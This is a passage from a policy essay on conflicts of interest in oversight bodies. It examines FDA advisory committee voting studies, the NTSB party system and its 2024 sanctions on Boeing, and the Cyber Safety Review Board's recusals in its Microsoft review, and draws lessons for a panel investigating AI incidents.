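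The health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter says in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* that industry representatives can point out practical constraints, such as manufacturing or supply problems. The sponsor also attends, but generally cannot raise such points unless a committee member asks. Industry representatives resemble the non-voting advisers that Fuller recommended for labour boards. Some proposals for assessing AI systems include non-voting industry consultants for similar reasons.

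### Two studies of the votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed the records of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings. Only 76 meetings had a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug that was suitable for the analysis.

In one test, they removed the votes of everyone with a conflict and recounted. The majority stayed on the same side every time. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. Much of this shift may be due to arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee backs a drug by twelve votes to none and three members have conflicts, removing their votes cuts the margin to nine, even though they voted like everyone else. Many of the votes were unanimous.

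A better test compares members within the same meeting, but at only 23 meetings did members disagree and some of them have conflicts. At those meetings, members with any conflict were 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. The link was clearest for members with ties to one of the sponsor's competitors, who were 20 per cent more likely to support the sponsor's drug. For ties to the sponsor itself, Lurie and colleagues had only 11 meetings and found no significant effect. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 61 per cent less likely to 39 per cent more likely, which is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

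In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Kanter, then publishing as Pham-Kanter, later analyzed a much larger data set of 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She estimated how a member's financial interests affected the odds of a vote for the sponsor, and separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a tie made no difference. The last column of the table converts her odds ratios into percentages for a drug on which members without ties split evenly.

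| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor if members without ties split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

There was no statistically significant effect for members with ties on both sides. In an interview with Relias Media, Pham-Kanter suggested that these members may depend less on any single firm, or may be a different kind of person, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. She also warned that biased advisers might collect extra ties to look neutral.

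### Small biases and safe majorities

The two studies are compatible. If members without ties split evenly, Pham-Kanter's figures imply that members with ties only to the sponsor are about 20 per cent more likely to vote for it, which is well within the wide interval that Lurie and colleagues reported. Lurie and colleagues also grouped exclusive ties to the sponsor with mixed ones, while Pham-Kanter found a bias only for exclusive ties.

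A real bias can also leave a committee's decision unchanged. Suppose two of a committee's twelve members have ties only to the sponsor, and each is ten percentage points more likely to vote yes because of them. On average this adds a fifth of a yes vote, which will seldom change the outcome. It is more likely to do so when the vote is close or many members have conflicts.

In 2005, after the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, a committee reviewed three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers voted for the drugs 93 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Even for 2001 to 2004, the record is too short to rule out that conflicted votes occasionally changed the outcome. If they decided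 one meeting in fifteen, a sample of 43 meetings would still include no such case about one time in twenty.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand later reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affect members' votes.

### What a count of votes leaves out

Neither study was an experiment. Puig and Strezhnev could randomly assign appointments to their arbitrators, but nobody assigns consulting contracts at random, and a company may hire experts who already like its drugs. This offers little reassurance to someone choosing a panel, because the company gains a friendly vote whether or not the contract changed the expert's opinion. The studies also cannot show which votes were correct, since some drugs deserve approval.

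Influence in discussion is harder to detect. If a respected member with a tie persuades the rest of the committee, everyone votes alike and comparing their votes shows no bias. Lurie and colleagues looked for such group effects by checking whether committees with more conflicted members were more favorable to the drug. They found no relationship, but they could not control for many other factors, such as how forceful the chair was. The FDA thinks discussion matters more than votes. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, quote the agency as saying that a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion". By that standard, a non-voting industry representative may have more influence than the lack of a vote suggests.

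The studies also cover only the people whom the FDA allowed to vote. In the early 2000s, it automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, so the studies don't include the most severe conflicts. But excluding people can leave a committee without relevant expertise. At a 2005 meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug, muraglitazar, the committee had no cardiologist present, partly because its only cardiologist member had a conflict.

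Some ties are easy to miss because the money goes to an organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 per cent, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Members of the public who speak at meetings may have closer ties, and sponsors sometimes pay for their travel. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour.

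### The 2025 directive

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer normally serve as official members of its advisory committees. The FDA made exceptions for seats required by statute and for rare cases where only a company employee has the necessary expertise. Company employees could still attend meetings and present their views. The FDA has since written this policy into the membership rules through committee notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Even where the law requires an industry seat, the commissioner or a delegate now decides case by case whether to invite its holder to a meeting.

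Makary called having industry employees as official members "a cozy relationship". But the industry representatives could not vote, and Kanter told BioSpace that the scientific members' industry ties were the harder problem. The voting studies support her, because they measured bias among voting experts, whose consulting fees and shares the directive did not address. The directive may do more to improve appearances than to reduce bias. The regulatory consultant Steven Grossman thought that industry representatives were useful and had little influence, but he admitted that their presence looked "jarring".

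A larger change followed when the FDA stopped holding most of its advisory committee meetings. Lawrence (2026) reported in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that it held 14 in 2025, down from 38 the year before. An official who spoke anonymously called the committees slow and costly, and said that some members might have conflicts of their own. Makary and other leaders held "expert panels" on subjects that interested them, but it was unclear how they screened the panellists for conflicts. Three officials also told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. A member with no company ties may still owe the seat to politicians who want a particular answer, which section 208 does not address.

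Drug committees resumed meeting on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. By July Makary had left, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had decided to restore their routine use, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). BioCentury also found that seven members of the panel on compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves, had ties to businesses selling or otherwise involved with peptides. Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026) reports that the gene therapy committee voted in July 9–3 against one disputed treatment and 10–3 for another. On 30 September the agency began a national drive to recruit voting experts and consumer representatives, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). So few committees have met since the directive that its effect on their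 advice would be hard to measure.

### From drug makers to AI developers

Pham-Kanter's warning about exclusive ties applies to AI if depending on one developer affects people as depending on one drug company does. That seems likely, and the effect could well be larger. Her figures describe people who had passed the FDA's checks, and the most common interests among the members Lurie and colleagues studied were consulting fees and investments. An engineer who receives both a salary and shares from an AI developer depends on it far more than a doctor who consults for a drug company a few days a year.

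Her more reassuring finding would help AI panels only if they could recruit experts with ties to several developers. Drug specialists can advise several rival companies, but AI has few leading developers, and many of its experts have ties to only one. Additional ties would also have to make people more independent. If people with several ties were already more independent before they formed them, encouraging AI experts to advise more companies would not make those experts more independent.

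The finding that conflicted members changed no outcomes depends on committees having plenty of other voters and fairly clear majorities. On a five-member AI panel, two developer employees would need only one more vote for a majority. Medicine also has a large supply of experts. Seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20 per cent, which suggests that the FDA could find experts without ties when it tried. A panel that needed someone familiar with the inside of a frontier AI model might not find one without ties.

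The effect of ties to a rival is harder to predict. The engineer from a competing developer in the hospital inquiry had an obvious reason to want a damning report, yet drug advisers with ties to a competitor were more favourable to the sponsor. Perhaps those advisers were friendly to the industry in general. AI developers might likewise be lenient towards a rival to avoid a strict precedent, but because they have so few competitors, each might gain more from another's disgrace. An AI panel could collect evidence on this by publishing its members' interests and individual votes, as the FDA's committees do, rather than only an agreed report.

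## Air-crash investigations and the manufacturer's role

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the manufacturer helps investigate. Its engineers examine the wreckage alongside government investigators but have no part in deciding why the aircraft crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, runs these investigations and calls this arrangement the party system. People who want a body to review AI incidents cite the NTSB more often than any other model, and several US bills would copy the agency for AI.

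The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to its publication *The Party System*. It cannot employ a specialist in every engine and flight-control system, so it uses outside specialists. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* says a major investigation could involve more than 100 technical specialists and as many as a dozen parties.

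### Who may be a party

The rules are in part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). A "party" here is an organisation that helps with the investigation, not one side of a dispute. The NTSB's investigator-in-charge may choose as parties only organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can supply qualified technical staff. These might be the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, has a right to take part. Under NTSB guidance, a company left out cannot appeal.

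A company must therefore have a tie to the accident to join the investigation, whereas a comparable tie would normally keep a voting member off an FDA drug committee. The rules are stricter about the individuals a company sends. As far as practicable, it should not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident, and it may not send anyone in a legal position or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. The guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* also excludes most corporate executives and, except in extremely rare cases, outside consultants, because the NTSB wants people who know their own company's products.

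The bar on lawyers and insurers is meant to keep the investigation separate from the lawsuits that follow a crash. A company's lawyer has a duty to protect the company, and might well advise its engineers to volunteer nothing. Each party's representative also signs a statement that they are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. The separation is incomplete, because the engineers still work for a company that has lawyers, and they acknowledge in the statement that the facts they learn may eventually be used in court.

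### From the wreckage to the probable cause

At the first meeting, the investigator-in-charge names the parties and assigns their specialists to groups. An NTSB employee chairs each group, which documents one aspect of the accident, such as the flight recorders or the aircraft's performance. Members must tell the chair immediately about anything they find, and no party may withhold relevant information. A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB the results. The NTSB alone decides when and how to test evidence and extract data.

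Each group writes field notes, which every member signs before leaving the scene. Members who still disagree with something sign anyway and mark their objection. The chair then drafts a factual report and sends it to the members for comment, but does not need their agreement. A manufacturer can therefore correct a mistake about one of its valves but cannot block an unwelcome fact. The factual reports go into a public file.

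The parties' direct role ends there, and NTSB staff analyse the facts without them. A party may still submit proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations in writing, which the NTSB also puts in the public file. The five board members then debate the final report and decide the probable cause at a public meeting, where the parties cannot address them. A party that disagrees with the result can petition the board to reconsider.

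This comes close to the arrangement that Fuller wanted for labour boards. The regulations describe NTSB investigations as "not adjudicatory" because they do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. But the board decides what happened, so its members still need to be impartial. The Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB, gave industry seats on the board itself.

### Keeping the board independent

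The president appoints the five board members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and at least three must have technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of transport safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) sets out these requirements, which limit political control of the board but do not mention ties to industry. General ethics law guards against financial ties. Board members are federal officers, so they are subject to section 208, the criminal statute that also covers FDA advisers.

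Ethics law does not stop companies from lobbying the NTSB's board. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former chair, said that American Airlines and Airbus both put intense pressure on members during the inquiry into the crash of American Airlines flight 587. The board changed the order in which staff had recommended listing the causes, placing more emphasis on the design of the Airbus's rudder controls and less on the airline's pilot training. Two members dissented. Conners maintained that lobbying had delayed investigations but never altered a result. The board may have changed the order because of lobbying, or because the report's new safety recommendations concerned the rudder. Outsiders cannot know which explanation is right, and the Congressional Research Service warned that a pattern of such decisions could make the public lose trust in the NTSB.

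### RAND's study

Jim Hall, who chaired the NTSB in the 1990s, strongly supported the party system. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, he said its premise is that everyone involved has "an overriding interest in safety". But he commissioned a $400,000 review from RAND, a research institute, after several difficult investigations. One was into TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that crashed into the Atlantic in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard.

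Investigators suspected that vapour had exploded in the 747's centre fuel tank. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reports that Boeing disputed this and told the NTSB it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory. But Boeing's military division had studied the heating of that tank for the US Air Force in 1980. The NTSB did not receive the study until June 1999, according to GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999). RAND had already begun its work by then. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

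RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), by Cynthia Lebow, Liam Sarsfield and colleagues, first appeared in summary in December 1999. It used quantitative and qualitative methods, including a survey of NTSB staff. NTSB employees worked 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42, and 40 per cent of the most experienced reported getting no training. These figures matter for conflicts of interest because an overworked investigator with outdated knowledge has to rely more on the manufacturer's explanations. In a review for an organisation of crash victims' families (*The Book Shelf*, 2001), Kahl noted that investigators had to "ask the right question" and be able to tell whether they were getting the right answers.

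Lebow and colleagues concluded that the party system works well under most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that may damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. They found that concern had grown as crashes became more expensive for the companies involved and the NTSB's findings became more important in lawsuits. Congress does not let lawyers use the statement of probable cause in court, but they can use the rest of the report. The separation of fact-finding from analysis therefore keeps companies away from the conclusion but, awkwardly, lets them help establish the facts that a jury may well hear.

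RAND's main remedy was to make the NTSB less dependent on the parties. It wanted experts from government laboratories, universities and private consultancies, who had previously given only occasional support, to become full participants in investigations. The NTSB would survey the country for suitable people, then sign standing agreements with their institutions. RAND called the agency "insular" for not using such expertise, Flight International reported. It recommended better training and a fuller statement of an accident's causes. According to Kahl, RAND also suggested letting claimants and their lawyers petition for reconsideration if a lawsuit uncovered new evidence.

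Lebow argued against giving victims' families a seat in the investigation, telling Salon that it would set off a rush by lawyers to sign up clients and that families lack the technical expertise. By 2007 the NTSB had a formal agreement with NASA and worked closely with several military laboratories, but the Congressional Research Service found that outside experts still largely played a supporting role.

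### What only the manufacturer knows

Defenders of the party system reply that nobody knows an aircraft as well as the company that designed it. In a case about the crash of a sightseeing aircraft, the federal appeals judge Stuart Kyle Duncan described manufacturers and operators as "uniquely positioned to shed light on what went wrong". Hall's favourite example was the Boeing 737's rudder. After a 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, investigators could only narrow the cause to the wind or the rudder mechanism. Boeing's own testing later showed that the rudder could jam, and an outside laboratory might never have thought of the right test. The company reported the problem to the NTSB, and the redesign and refitting cost well over $100 million.

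The rudder inquiry also shows the system at its weakest. Key parts of the crashed plane's rudder mechanism went missing for months while Boeing and United Airlines were examining it, then turned up at a United facility. The NTSB accepted that this was an honest mistake. But the two companies then found rudder problems in another 737 during routine maintenance, and did not tell the NTSB until they had had a chance to run tests. The agency criticised them publicly.

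Supporters say that the parties check one another because an airline would rather blame the aircraft and its manufacturer would rather blame the crew. A former chair of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the NTSB told Salon that he could not recall a party withholding information. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, remembered delays, shadings and misleading statements "all the time". Both men may be right about different cases. As with the assessors in Langborger's case, this protection works only when the parties' interests conflict, and Boeing and United may both have wanted to understand the faulty rudder before anyone else heard about it.

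The manufacturer can share what it knows through the fact-finding groups and its written analysis without having a vote on the cause.

### The sanctions against Boeing in 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. On 25 June, while the investigation was under way, a senior Boeing executive discussed the accident at a media briefing without the NTSB's knowledge or consent. In a letter to Boeing's chief executive, the NTSB (2024) complained that she had released unpublished information and speculated about possible causes. Some of what she told reporters was inaccurate or new to the investigators. Boeing had also portrayed the inquiry as a search for the person responsible for the work on the door plug, when the NTSB was looking for the accident's probable cause.

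This was the NTSB's second warning to Boeing that year. In the letter, the NTSB also objected to a statement by Boeing's chief engineer that design and manufacturing had nothing to do with an incident on another 737, which the NTSB was still investigating. Boeing was publicly doing analysis that the party system reserves for the NTSB. A manufacturer that gives its explanation first can shape what people believe long before the official report appears.

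The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation but instead kept it as a party and ended its access to the information the agency was producing. The agency would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing in August, where the company, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the agency would give details to the Department of Justice, which was already investigating Boeing. Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* reports that Boeing said it deeply regretted some of its comments.

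The penalty took away the benefits of being a party but left the duties in place. Expulsion might have been worse for the investigation, because Boeing would no longer have been obliged, as a party, to hand over its internal reviews, and the NTSB would have had to rely more on subpoenas. Fines would have had little effect, since the maximum civil penalty in the 2022 rules, which covers only certain breaches, was $1,850. A media briefing is easy to detect, but a company that withholds a document, as Boeing did with its 1980 study, may escape notice for years.

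### An accident on the developer's servers

Under the NTSB's rules, the hospital inquiry could admit the developer as a party, though its representative should preferably not be an engineer directly involved in the failure. The testing firm might qualify because it worked on the system, but it should send someone other than the person who passed the system. The rival company would not qualify, since none of its products was involved, and its engineer is not really the impartial outsider RAND had in mind. Whoever took part would leave before the analysis began.

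The evidence would be harder to secure than in an air crash. An airline must preserve the wreckage, records and recordings until the NTSB takes custody of them, and investigators can walk around a damaged aircraft. The hospital's AI system leaves no wreckage, and its logs and the exact version of the model that ran that night may exist only on the developer's servers, where routine updates could overwrite them within days. An AI panel would need a preservation rule that took effect immediately, the power to copy the data, and staff who could tell whether the copy was complete. Aircraft electronics have been creating a similar problem for decades. Lebow pointed out in 1999 that a fault in a modern aircraft's electronics can pass from one system to another and sometimes makes it impossible to determine what happened.

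People investigating an AI incident would have one advantage over air-crash investigators. If the developer has kept the model and its inputs, they can rerun the same case hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. They may need the developer's computers to do this, though.

AI accident investigations would also have fewer people to contradict the developer. The airline, the pilots and the FAA all know a good deal about an aircraft from their own work. A hospital may know almost nothing about how its dosing system makes decisions, so the mutual suspicion that supporters of the party system rely on would be weak. RAND's remedy is more promising but would be harder to apply to AI. The NTSB could turn to NASA and military laboratories that already understood aircraft, whereas a government would have to find or train comparable AI experts before an accident happened and give them enough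 access to commercial systems to stay up to date.

The hardest problem is that an AI developer may also control the tools of analysis. A Boeing engineer and a government metallurgist can examine the same cracked bolt, but nobody can read millions of log entries or the internal workings of a large model without software, and the developer may own the best software for the job. Whoever runs it has to decide which entries to sample and what counts as an error. Those choices are part of the analysis, even if the results go into a report labelled "factual". A developer that runs the software could therefore influence the panel's conclusion without taking part in its discussions.

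The NTSB's exclusive control over testing and data extraction is therefore the rule an AI panel most needs to copy. The panel's own staff should choose the tests and run the software, with the developer's engineers there to explain it. If the work can be done only with the developer's software, the staff could first try it on failures whose causes they already know. If they cannot check a result at all, the panel should state in its report that it has only the developer's word for it.

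## The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious hacking incidents for the US government from February 2022 to January 2025, included security executives from technology companies as full voting members. By contrast, the NTSB lets Boeing's engineers examine wreckage alongside its investigators but does not let them sit on its board.

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the board to review major cyber incidents, starting with the attack on SolarWinds, a software company that served the government and thousands of businesses. Russian state hackers had used its products to steal information from several federal agencies. The board had 15 unpaid members, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Eight were government officials and seven came from the private sector, including Google, Palo Alto Networks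 and Verizon.

The director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, appointed the members. The chair had to be an official and the deputy chair a private member. The board could only give advice and could not force anyone to hand over evidence. A majority had to approve each report, and members who disagreed could attach their own. The board's budget of $3.2 million paid for seven support staff.

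### Executives in a personal capacity

The private members were special government employees, so section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, covered them as it covers FDA advisers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) directed them to serve in their personal capacities and not to reflect "the equities of any current or previous employer or sector". But under the department's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022), the membership was to include "representatives of a broad and inclusive range of industries". One member, a Google executive, was there partly because of her experience at the company but was expected to disregard its interests.

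Members filed financial disclosure forms and took ethics training every year. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, said in a podcast interview that members had to list every asset, share and source of income, and that the department's career ethics lawyers checked each member for conflicts before each review (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*). Leaving these checks to career lawyers matters because a political appointee who decided on recusals could use them to remove awkward members.

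The charter also banned members from using anything they learned on the board to benefit their employers or themselves. Members who broke the ban could lose their seats and might face prosecution. A member could vote fairly and still do harm by telling colleagues about a rival's weaknesses. The ban reduces that risk but cannot remove it, because a member who goes back to designing a competing product cannot forget what the rival told the board.

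### Microsoft's stolen key

The board's first two reviews covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and a criminal group called Lapsus$. The third examined the failings of a single company, Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that systems accept as proof that a user has logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it on company and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

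The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in 2021 but left it active, and it lacked security controls that other cloud companies had. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation for the theft. It admitted to the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until the following March, after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

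Microsoft accepted responsibility for every failing in the report and agreed to carry out the board's recommendations. The report's severity is some evidence that a board with industry members can criticise a powerful company, but it is weak evidence that members would be as hard on their own employers, because nobody from Microsoft was on the board.

### Who stepped aside

Heather Adkins, a Google vice president and the board's deputy chair, announced her recusal on 11 August 2023, the day the review began. Silvers told Pell and colleagues that Adkins had recused herself because Google competes directly with Microsoft in several lines of business. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a think tank, replaced her as deputy chair for the review.

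Accounts differ on how many others withdrew. A draft of CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a question-and-answer document from early 2024, says the department recused four members and twelve took part. ProPublica counted six recusals: three private members, two officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI. The Office and the FBI each sent a replacement, so the department may have counted only some of the officials. No one replaced the private members.

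CRN's *Microsoft Exchange Online Breach Receives U.S. Review Board Scrutiny* named five of the board's private members when the review began. Comparing those names with the participants listed in the board's report shows which of the five were not on the report's list.

| Private member | Affiliation | Took part in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Heather Adkins | Google | No |
| Wendi Whitmore | Palo Alto Networks | No |
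| Katie Moussouris | Luta Security | No |
| Dmitri Alperovitch | Silverado Policy Accelerator; co-founder of CrowdStrike | Yes |
| Jerry Davis | Truist Bank | Yes |
| Chris Novak | Verizon | Yes |
| Tony Sager | Center for Internet Security | Yes |

At least one employee of a direct rival of Microsoft therefore stepped aside, and probably two did, since Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft both sell security products. Silvers gave a reason only for Adkins, and the department would not tell ProPublica why the officials had withdrawn.

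Some members who stayed also had industry ties. Alperovitch had been chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, another security company that competes with Microsoft, and the charter set no cooling-off period for people who had left a competitor. The ethics lawyers found no conflict for any of the twelve participants. The members' financial forms were confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached that view.

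Adkins lost her role in this review but stayed on the board. CISA's director reappointed her as deputy chair in May 2024, according to Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership*.

### Protecting an employer, blaming a rival

*Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a 2024 paper from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that a private member might avoid investigating their own employer or look for chances to investigate its competitors. An employee who protects the company leaves its customers unaware of a danger. A competitor's employee may exaggerate the danger, and some of those customers may then move to the competitor. Exaggeration is probably harder for readers to notice, because a harsh report looks independent.

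A competitor may also have reasons to be lenient, as the drug committee votes suggested. The Microsoft review covered security across the cloud industry, and many of its recommendations were for every large provider. CISA planned to publish a yearly assessment of how well each provider followed those recommendations. If Adkins had taken part, she would have been judging Google's rival while helping to write recommendations for Google. She might have had reason both to blame Microsoft and to ask little of cloud companies in general. The charter covered both situations by treating a member's assessment "of itself or of a competitor" as a potential conflict.

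Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still objected to the board's membership, telling Congress in June 2024 that it was "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of a company under review. He warned that the next company might be less willing to share everything, but said he was less concerned about how this review had gone than about people exploiting others' mistakes in future (House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025)). He did not mention in that exchange that Adkins had withdrawn.

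Rivals had also influenced the review as witnesses. The board interviewed Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and it criticised Microsoft partly because other providers had better controls. Smith did not believe that the board had shown Microsoft what its competitors said about their own security, though he was not certain. If he was right, Microsoft could not properly challenge the comparison. Fuller saw the same unfairness in private conversations between a judge and one side. The other companies had good reason to keep their security details secret, but the board could have given Microsoft a summary to answer.

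Recusing everyone who works for a competitor would be a much bigger problem for an AI board. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost three of its seven private-sector members to recusal in the Microsoft review. If an AI board had one member from each of the five leading developers, an accident at any of those developers would disqualify all five members, one because they work for the developer and the other four because they work for its competitors. The five could vote only on incidents that were not mainly about one leading developer's conduct, so the board would lose their votes in the cases where it most needed their expertise.

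### The review that never happened

Members recuse themselves only after someone has chosen a case. The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, even though the president had ordered it to start there. Silvers said that others had already studied the attack closely. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that officials wanted to avoid documenting "serious negligence by the U.S. government". The lack of a review also spared Microsoft scrutiny, since the hackers had used a flaw in one of its products. ProPublica reported that the company had long known about the flaw and refused to fix it.

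Nobody has shown that officials dropped the case to protect themselves. But only the president, the secretary of homeland security and CISA's director could normally assign a review. CISA's job includes protecting the agencies that the hackers had entered, so its director had an interest in which failures the board examined. The ethics lawyers' checks on members' finances would not reveal this conflict of interest.

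CISA's closeness to the board caused another problem during the fourth review, of Chinese intrusions into US telecoms networks. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), Jeff Greene, who worked at CISA and sat on the board, recalls that companies feared CISA would pass on to the board anything they disclosed when asking for help. He spent months assuring them it would not. Some companies were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. He now thinks the board's staff should move out of CISA.

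### Proposals for a stronger board

Three witnesses discussed reforms at a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators. She said that if the NTSB worked like the board, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate crashes. Her comparison is slightly unfair, since the board's recusal rules would have removed Boeing's pilot from a Boeing inquiry. But they would probably not have removed the head of the FAA, and a senior CISA official did take part in the board's Microsoft review.

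Wheeler also argued that members with other full-time jobs had no time for thorough investigations. She said the first two reports contained little advice beyond updating software and using better login checks. The Microsoft report, published two months after her criticism, was much more specific.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council disagreed that every member should be free of conflicts. He said such a board would be so disconnected from the systems it investigated "as to make its work nearly meaningless". He wanted a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to withdraw. DFRLab turned this into a proposal for a board with equal numbers of full-time members and part-time members from industry. A full-time chair, appointed by the president, would break ties. The full-time members could therefore outvote the industry members if they voted together, and recusals would strengthen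 their position.

Silvers objected to calls for a separate agency, saying it would be "exceedingly expensive", take many years to build and draw scarce experts away from other parts of government. DFRLab's proposal partly meets this objection, because the board could stay inside the department at first and become independent later, as the NTSB did. Greene would keep the mixed membership but let the board add temporary voting members for particular reviews. These members would need the same ethics checks, because they might bring conflicts of their own.

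The witnesses also disagreed about whether the board should be able to subpoena evidence. Wheeler thought only an independent board should have this power, because subpoenas might look like an attack on competitors if industry members used them, or like indirect regulation if officials did. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 80 member companies include Google and Microsoft, wanted to wait for new rules on reporting cyber incidents. He warned that subpoenas would make CISA's relations with companies more adversarial. Herr called subpoenas a basic tool for any complex investigation. Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily, but Silvers said some companies had refused to help with an earlier review.

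Miller's companies disagreed on whether industry employees should sit on the board. Some valued what security firms know about current threats, while others worried about competitive bias. But they agreed that the government should choose both members and cases more openly. DFRLab suggested public criteria for choosing cases, such as how much harm an incident did and whether the same failure could happen elsewhere. It also wanted the board to publish its criteria for recusal.

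CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (February 2024) listed the factors officials considered when choosing a case, including an incident's severity and whether others had already analysed it. But the last was "any other factor" that would make a review in the public and national interest, so officials could still justify almost any choice. It explained when members would have to step aside, but not how the lawyers decided whether an interest was serious enough to require this.

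### The recusal clause in the draft bill

In 2023 the department drafted a law to make the board permanent. Under the draft, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a non-federal member "may not participate personally and substantially in any particular matter" in which "the member's non-Federal employer has a financial interest". This includes investigations, requests for information and reviews of cyber incidents.

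The wording closely follows section 208. It would clearly keep a Microsoft employee out of a review of Microsoft. Whether it would exclude a Google employee is less clear, because the clause does not mention competitors. Google probably has a financial interest in a report that might drive away Microsoft's customers, but a lawyer could argue that the gain is too uncertain to count. The charter's reference to competitors is safer, and an AI board should copy it.

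The clause covered only a member's employer, but elsewhere the bill applied section 208 to non-federal members, so their own shares and their families' interests would count too. The clause did not provide for waivers, and the bill did not say whether a waiver under section 208 would be enough to let a member take part.

The clause also does not apply to federal members. An official whose agency failed to detect an attack may badly want to hide that failure but has no financial interest in the review, so Section 208 would not normally require that official to withdraw either.

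The bill would also have required that the numbers of federal and non-federal members never differ by more than one. This rule would have covered the standing membership but not the group taking part in a given review. The board already met that standard, with eight officials and seven private members, but after the recusals eight officials and four private members reviewed Microsoft. To keep the balance in each review, a board would need substitutes for the private members as well as for the officials.

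Under the bill, only federal members could vote on subpoenas, and two-thirds of those voting would have to agree. Miller thought companies might still see a conflict if a board that included their competitors demanded their documents. ProPublica reported that nobody in Congress had introduced the bill by the summer of 2024.

### Dismissal during the Salt Typhoon review

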